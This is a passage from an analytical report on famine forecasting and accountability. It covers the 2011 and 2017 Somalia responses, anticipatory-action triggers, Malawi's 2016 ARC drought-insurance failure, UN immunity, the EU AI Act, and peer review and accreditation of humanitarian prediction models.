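The 2011 Somali famine is the clearest case of donors failing to act on a warning. According to HeiGIT's summary of a study by Hillbruner and Moloney, FEWS NET's warnings were timely and accurate, but decision-makers did not act on them. About half of the 260,000 deaths occurred before the UN declared famine, according to Edwards.

One major obstacle was donors' counter-terrorism rules, which restricted aid to Somalia. Officials took months to negotiate a way around them. They reached a solution at about the same time as the declaration, so the declaration was probably not the only reason funding then rose elevenfold.

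In 2017, donors acted on a projection for Somalia. Funding nearly tripled, and the country did not pass the famine thresholds. Maxwell, Day and Hailey attribute the faster response partly to lessons from 2011. They argue that donors should respond to credible warnings, and that making famine declarations easier would only make it harder to identify the worst crises.

### Whether triggers remove the delay

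These cases support a serious objection to investing in better forecasts: politics limits the response more than forecast accuracy does, and a more accurate forecast saves nobody if no decision depends on it. In 2011, donors would have learned nothing from a perfect model that FEWS NET had not already told them, and the model could not have changed counter-terrorism law or moved money between budgets. The same is true of many current crises. Funding for food and nutrition aid in the five worst hotspots fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025, but not because donors lacked evidence of hunger there.

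Supporters of triggers agree that political delay is the problem and say triggers are designed to remove it. Donors commit the money and agree on the rule before anyone knows which crisis will come next. In the Centre for Humanitarian Data's account, Catherine Sozi, then the UN's humanitarian coordinator in Ethiopia, recalls that in late 2020 politicians and the media were occupied with Tigray and nobody was paying attention to the failed rains. Because of the trigger, she says, "We didn't need to wait for people to suffer".

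Releasing aid when a forecast crosses a threshold is a good approach to droughts. In Ethiopia, the money arrived before the drought became news, though recipients wanted it sooner. But people still had to make political decisions at other stages. Objections from aid groups delayed approval of the Ethiopian plan until the first opportunity to act had passed, and officials then chose to split the payment. A drought trigger also doesn't help people whose main problem is war, as in Tigray.

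The larger limitation is how little money is committed in advance. The encyclopedia article *Anticipatory action* puts funding for such work in 2024 at $110.7 million across 45 countries, or about $6.50 for each of the 17 million people reached. The total is less than 2% of the roughly $6 billion a year that IPC grades help to direct, and it also had to cover floods, storms and other hazards. An article on ReliefWeb about eastern Africa says anticipatory action there has yet to reach "meaningful scale".

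A trigger can speed up only money that someone has already set aside. In late 2024, the UN said Ethiopia urgently needed at least $550 million to prepare for a projected drought, allAfrica reported. According to the Ethiopia Humanitarian Fund (2025), early-action allocations totaled $18 million, about 3% of that amount. Six sources had forecast below-average rain, so a lack of warning does not explain the shortfall.

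## Who answers for an error

When a forecast fails and people go hungry, asking who is responsible can mean asking who caused the error, who has to explain it, or who has to put it right. These may be three different parties. The people who went hungry can rarely require any of them to act.

### A missed emergency

Suppose a fund sends aid to a district whenever a model puts the probability of Phase 4 (Emergency) at 0.25 or more. The model gives one district 0.2, so no aid comes, and six months later the district is in Phase 4.

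A district rated at 0.2 can reach Phase 4 without anyone having made an error. If the model's probabilities are reliable, about 20 of every 100 districts with that rating will reach Phase 4, and a fund with a cut-off of 0.25 has decided in advance not to help them early. Someone can test the probabilities by checking the other districts rated near 0.2. If 10 out of 50 reached Phase 4, the model was working properly, but if 25 did, its probabilities were much too low.

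Now suppose an investigator finds that the national statistics office reported a 10% rise in food prices when the actual rise was 40%. With the correct prices, the same version of the model gives 0.31, and the fund would have paid. The statistics office caused the error, but others could have caught it or reduced its effects.

| Who | What they should explain | What they can put right |
|---|---|---|
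| Data supplier | How it collected the prices, and when it learned they were wrong | Correct the prices and warn everyone who used them |
| Model builder | Which version and data produced 0.2, and whether anyone compared the official prices with other sources | Rerun the model for every district that the wrong prices affected |
| Working group | Why its own projection missed the emergency, and whether the past phases used to train the model were too low | Reassess the district |
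| Trigger's author | Why the cut-off was 0.25, and how many missed emergencies that was expected to allow | Add another way to release money when the model misses a crisis |
| Donor | Why it relied on one figure, and whether it had other warnings | Send money now |
| Government | Why its prices were wrong, and what it did for the district itself | Send food, and let aid workers and surveyors in |

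The statistics office is at fault but cannot feed anyone, and the donor that has the money followed its own rule. If only the party at fault had to provide a remedy, the district would get nothing. The duty to help therefore has to fall on whoever is able to help, before anyone has settled who is to blame.

A 1991 UN General Assembly resolution gives each state the first responsibility for victims of emergencies on its territory, and this duty does not depend on the model. Donors generally accept no legal duty to help a particular district.

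### Malawi's drought insurance

Something similar happened with a drought model in Malawi in 2016. The government had paid $4.7 million for a policy from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an insurer set up through the African Union. ARC's model used satellite rainfall data to estimate whether maize had received enough water, and then how many people the shortfall affected. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017) reports that the policy would pay only if that number exceeded 1.39 million.

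After a severe drought, the government, working with UN agencies and aid groups, estimated that 6.5 million people needed food, while the model's estimate was 20,594.

African Risk Capacity (2016) looked for the cause and found that the satellite data agreed with rain gauges and the model had worked as designed. But household surveys carried out with Malawian researchers showed that many farmers had switched to maize that ripens in 90 days, while the model assumed a variety that takes 120–140 days. Fast-ripening maize suffers more from a badly timed dry spell because later rain cannot make up for it. When ARC corrected this assumption, the model's figure rose to about 2 million. ARC amended the policy and agreed to pay about $8.1 million.

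The two sides explained the cause differently, and both accounts could be right. ARC's chair said the case showed that "national input data" needed to be validated more carefully, which puts much of the responsibility on Malawi. Reeves, writing for ActionAid, a charity critical of this kind of insurance, points out that ARC and the government had agreed on the assumption together. He also reports that an interim ARC analysis suggested the mistake may have come from fitting the model to past droughts instead of current farming.

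The government had planned on receiving any payout in May 2016, but the money arrived in January 2017. It covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response, although the insurance was only meant to cover a small part. ARC confirmed to Reeves that it had no set procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay. A senior Malawian official told him that ARC's secretariat had refused to review the decision, so the government had to take its case to the board. ARC said there had been no negotiation, only an agreement to change the crop in the policy.

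Malawi could press its claim because it had bought a policy. The farmers had no such contract, and those ActionAid interviewed had never heard of ARC. People in a district that the IPC or FEWS NET has graded too low have no contract to claim on either, and usually their government doesn't have one.

### What the IPC and FEWS NET have to explain

Before publishing, an IPC working group assesses its own analysis and can ask for an outside quality review. This review is meant to improve the analysis before release, not to investigate a classification that later proves wrong. After each round, the group's members must also consider what went badly, such as poor evidence or timing, and share the lessons with the IPC's Global Support Unit.

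The IPC manual tells groups to document their evidence, provide it on request, and list every analyst's name, organisation and area of expertise. An outsider who obtained these records could learn what evidence the group had and who took part, but not necessarily who argued for 19% in Phase 3+ instead of 20%. Groups do not have to document a minority view.

Famine classifications get much more scrutiny than classifications of less severe phases. Israel could dispute the Gaza finding figure by figure partly because the Famine Review Committee had published its report. Nobody has to publish a comparable report when a district projected to be in Phase 3 ends up in Phase 4, although this is much more common than famine.

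FEWS NET takes sole responsibility for the grades it publishes on its own, but the IPC's rules do not say what happens if a grade is wrong. Its obligation to its funder, the US government, is much stronger, because a client can demand corrections, decline to renew the contract or stop paying. When USAID asked FEWS NET to withdraw its alert on north Gaza, the alert came down within a day or so of publication. People in the districts that FEWS NET grades have no part in that contract, and a resident who thought a grade was too low would have no comparable power.

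### Courts and complaints

A lawsuit over a bad classification would almost certainly fail. Under a 1946 treaty, the UN is immune from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity. A 1947 treaty gives similar protection to specialised agencies such as FAO, which hosts the IPC's support unit.

The cholera outbreak in Haiti shows how far this immunity extends. UN peacekeepers brought the disease there in 2010, and it killed around 10,000 people. Victims sued, and in 2016 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. The 1946 treaty also requires the UN to provide some way of settling private claims, but the UN had refused to consider the victims' claims, saying they would involve reviewing political and policy matters. It could even more easily give that reason for refusing claims over a food security classification. The UN's secretary-general later apologised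 to Haitians and promised a programme of help, so the UN can still offer an explanation or a remedy voluntarily, but victims cannot compel it to do either.

US law is hardly more promising for a claim about FEWS NET. The statute that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims arising in a foreign country. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the negligent decision was made in the United States.

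Aid groups and private companies do not have the UN's immunity. But a plaintiff would have to show that the forecaster owed them a legal duty, and that a correct warning would have brought aid in time. The second point would be very hard to prove, because famine warnings have often brought no increase in funding.

Complaints are a more realistic route, and many aid agencies have hotlines or complaint desks. These mainly handle problems with existing aid, such as a family missing from a ration list or a worker demanding a bribe. They are not designed for complaints that a whole district has been put in the wrong phase.

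The IPC's procedures allow working groups and IPC partners, but not residents, to request an outside review of a disputed Phase 4 classification or a possible famine. Residents can try to persuade an aid organization in the working group to speak for them, but people in the most isolated districts are the least likely to know one.

A complaint procedure for residents would have to allow for the fact that people may overstate their need to get aid. The IPC could deal with this by letting complaints prompt a check of the evidence without changing the phase. Even a complaint that no surveyor had visited a district would be useful and fairly easy to verify.

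### Whether AI law applies

The EU's AI Act is the most comprehensive AI law so far, but its strictest rules probably do not cover models that forecast phases. Those rules apply to listed high-risk uses, such as deciding whether individuals qualify for essential public benefits and setting priorities for dispatching emergency services. Forecasting that a district will be in Phase 3+ is neither. The Act's right to an explanation covers only certain decisions made with high-risk systems, so residents of the district could not use it.

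The Act also applies mainly to AI systems that are sold or used in the EU or whose results are used there. The model led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is among the most likely to be covered, because EU institutions are subject to the Act, but systems built and used solely for scientific research are exempt. If the Commission began using the forecasts to allocate aid, the exemption would no longer apply, though the model would probably still not count as high-risk.

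Whether the Act covers a system also depends on how the system was built. According to the Act's preamble, the law is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. CERES, the weekly forecasting system whose weights Pedersen chose by hand, might therefore fall outside the law, while a trained model that gave the same probability for the same country would fall inside it.

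Data protection law is unlikely to help, since it protects individuals and these models mostly use figures for whole areas. OCHA's drought trigger in Niger, for example, used no personal data, according to a review.

### Peer review of humanitarian models

OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data has run the most developed scheme for checking models before agencies act on them. The Centre set out the first version in *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019). An organisation submits its model, and three outside experts assess its technical quality, ethics and usefulness for aid work. The Centre recruits the experts, who are unpaid and may not review a model from their own organisation. The organisation receives the results privately and decides whether to publish them.

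The ethical reviewer fills in a table with a row for each group that has a stake in the model, such as the affected population, the host government or the donor. The columns include false alarms, missed crises, bias and "gaming", and the reviewer marks each consequence as good, worrisome or bad. This makes the reviewer consider that a missed crisis may be unacceptable to the people affected, while a false alarm may be unacceptable to the donor. But the reviewer completes the table with the organisation that submitted the model, and the affected population has no say in how its row is filled in.

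The Centre tested the scheme with the Netherlands Red Cross's data team and the Danish Refugee Council, and found that the first version focused too much on technical documents. *An updated peer review framework for predictive analytics* added standard forms and a step-by-step guide to the ethical review. The scheme is still advisory. Poirier, in *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, describes it as support for model developers, with a list of 17 ethical issues to consider.

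The Centre also submitted its own work. UN OCHA's *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Burkina Faso* (2022) summarises a review of a rainfall trigger that the Centre's team had built. The technical reviewer, from the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre, judged it ready for a pilot but wanted more thought about the effects of a false alarm. Four months later, the ethical reviewer found serious gaps:

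- Outsiders had no way to learn how the model worked or why it had released money.
- The plan said little about involving affected communities or local organisations.
- Nobody had fully analysed the possible harms and benefits, including whether the $15 million would do more good elsewhere.
- Nobody had the power to stop a payment, although the evaluation of Ethiopia's trigger had recommended this.

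OCHA deserves credit for publishing these findings about its own model. The findings show that outside reviewers can find problems the builders missed. But the scheme gave the reviewers no power to make OCHA fix anything, and an organisation with more to hide could have kept the same report private.

In *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Niger* (Anticipatory Action Working Group, Niger, 2023), the ethical reviewer considered who would suffer from each kind of error. A missed drought would deprive communities of timely aid. A false alarm would waste money and could make donors lose confidence in the trigger. The reviewer thought a false alarm more tolerable, because the planned activities would benefit people even without a drought. Still, communities harmed by a missed drought have no recourse comparable to the donors' ability to end a trigger that wastes their money.

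### Accrediting each version

In a 2026 comment, Anderson and colleagues oppose letting AI replace analysts. According to WorldPop's summary, they propose a stricter system in which each model has numbered versions and independent auditors accredit it as suitable for informing decisions about preparedness.

In the invented case, version numbers would let an investigator rerun the exact model that gave 0.2. Without them, the builder might test a newer version, get 0.31, and not know whether the corrected prices or a change in the model had caused the difference. Accreditation would mean that someone other than the builder had judged the model fit for a particular use. A model might be good enough to help analysts decide where to survey but not to release money automatically.

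An audit can still miss important errors. Auditors who compare forecasts only with published phases will approve a model that has learned to repeat the analysts' undercounting. A model can also go out of date. An auditor who tested ARC's model on earlier Malawian droughts might well have approved it, because the crop assumption was reasonable until farmers changed what they planted. GFDRR (2017), a disaster-risk programme at the World Bank, estimated how uncertain the model's results were for Malawian maize, but only after the failure. Accreditation should therefore expire after a fixed time, and auditors should check the assumptions against current conditions.

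Someone would also have to enforce the system, and donors are in the best position to do so, by refusing to tie money to any model without a current, published audit. The auditors would need funding that does not depend on the model builder or on one donor. The rules would also have to make clear that a certificate does not excuse an agency for ignoring later evidence that the model is wrong.

### Whether a human reviewer keeps responsibility clear

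Becker-Reshef, who co-wrote the proposal that analysts review every forecast, says in the University of Maryland's account that early warning depends on experts who "remain accountable for the final assessments and forecasts". This is attractive because there is always someone to ask for an explanation.

The HLPE-FSN, the UN's expert panel on food security, is more sceptical. In a 2026 note on AI, it suggests that organisations are using a "human in the loop" to take the blame for an AI tool's mistakes. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a model's output, and of institutions losing the ability to do the work themselves. The panel asks who is responsible when a system fails, how anyone will detect the error and whether affected people can appeal.

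Workload alone could make a review meaningless. Machefer and colleagues used a dataset covering 5,508 districts. An analyst who spent five minutes on each district's forecast would need 459 hours, or more than 11 working weeks. With monthly forecasts, a lone reviewer would approve most of them unread.

A reviewer also has reason to defer to the model. Suppose she raises its forecast from 0.2 to 0.3 because she has heard that the main road is closed. If no emergency follows, people may blame her for wasting money. If she instead leaves it at 0.2 and the district goes into Phase 4, she can say she followed the model. The opposite danger is that an official presses her to lower a forecast of 0.3, as South Sudan's government pressed analysts before and during the dispute of 2020.

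One remedy is for reviewers to write down their own estimate before they see the model's, and to give a reason for any later change. If their final figures nearly always match the model's even when their first estimates did not, they are probably deferring to it. A change from 0.3 to 0.2 with no stated reason would suggest pressure. Curtis and colleagues call for shared standards that define who is responsible for interpreting a model, checking it and acting on it. Without such measures, a reviewer can be blamed for an error because she signed off on the figure, even if she could not have prevented it.

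Review still makes sense where the stakes are high and the number of forecasts is manageable. Analysts could concentrate on districts near a cut-off and those where the model disagrees with other evidence. A person with the power to stop a payment might also have questioned Somalia's drought money in 2020, when there was no drought. But officials could put pressure on that person too, so any decision to stop a payment should come with published reasons.

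### Whether a logged model is better than a committee

Some people may think that using models risks little, because IPC working groups already reach their decisions in private and nobody can rerun their discussions. A model can at least produce a complete record. For example, each CERES forecast comes with a list of the evidence behind it and a test to apply after 90 days.

The Malawi case supports this argument. Investigators traced the failure to one assumption, and when they changed it, the estimate rose from about 20,000 people to 2 million. If a working group had wrongly put 19% of a district in Phase 3+, investigators could have reviewed the evidence, but they could not have isolated the cause in this way.

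However, Malawi also shows that a log can help people find the cause of an error but does not oblige anyone to answer their questions or compensate them. Six months after ARC agreed to pay, Reeves could still find no detailed public analysis of the model's results. ARC paid because Malawi had a contract and a government willing to argue, with help from journalists and campaigners.

The log also has to be protected from tampering by its owner. Pedersen stores the CERES record in Git, which tracks changes to files. The owner of a Git repository can rewrite its history, though anyone who had kept an earlier copy could detect this. An independent archive would be safer.

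Working groups are already partly accountable, because their member organisations are known and they publish a written justification that others can criticise. The IPC could make them more accountable without replacing them, by requiring each group to publish its evidence for every area, the range of estimates its members proposed and any dissent. It should not name the analysts behind those estimates, because officials could then punish them more easily. A model's log carries less of this risk, as long as it doesn't name anyone who overrode the forecast.
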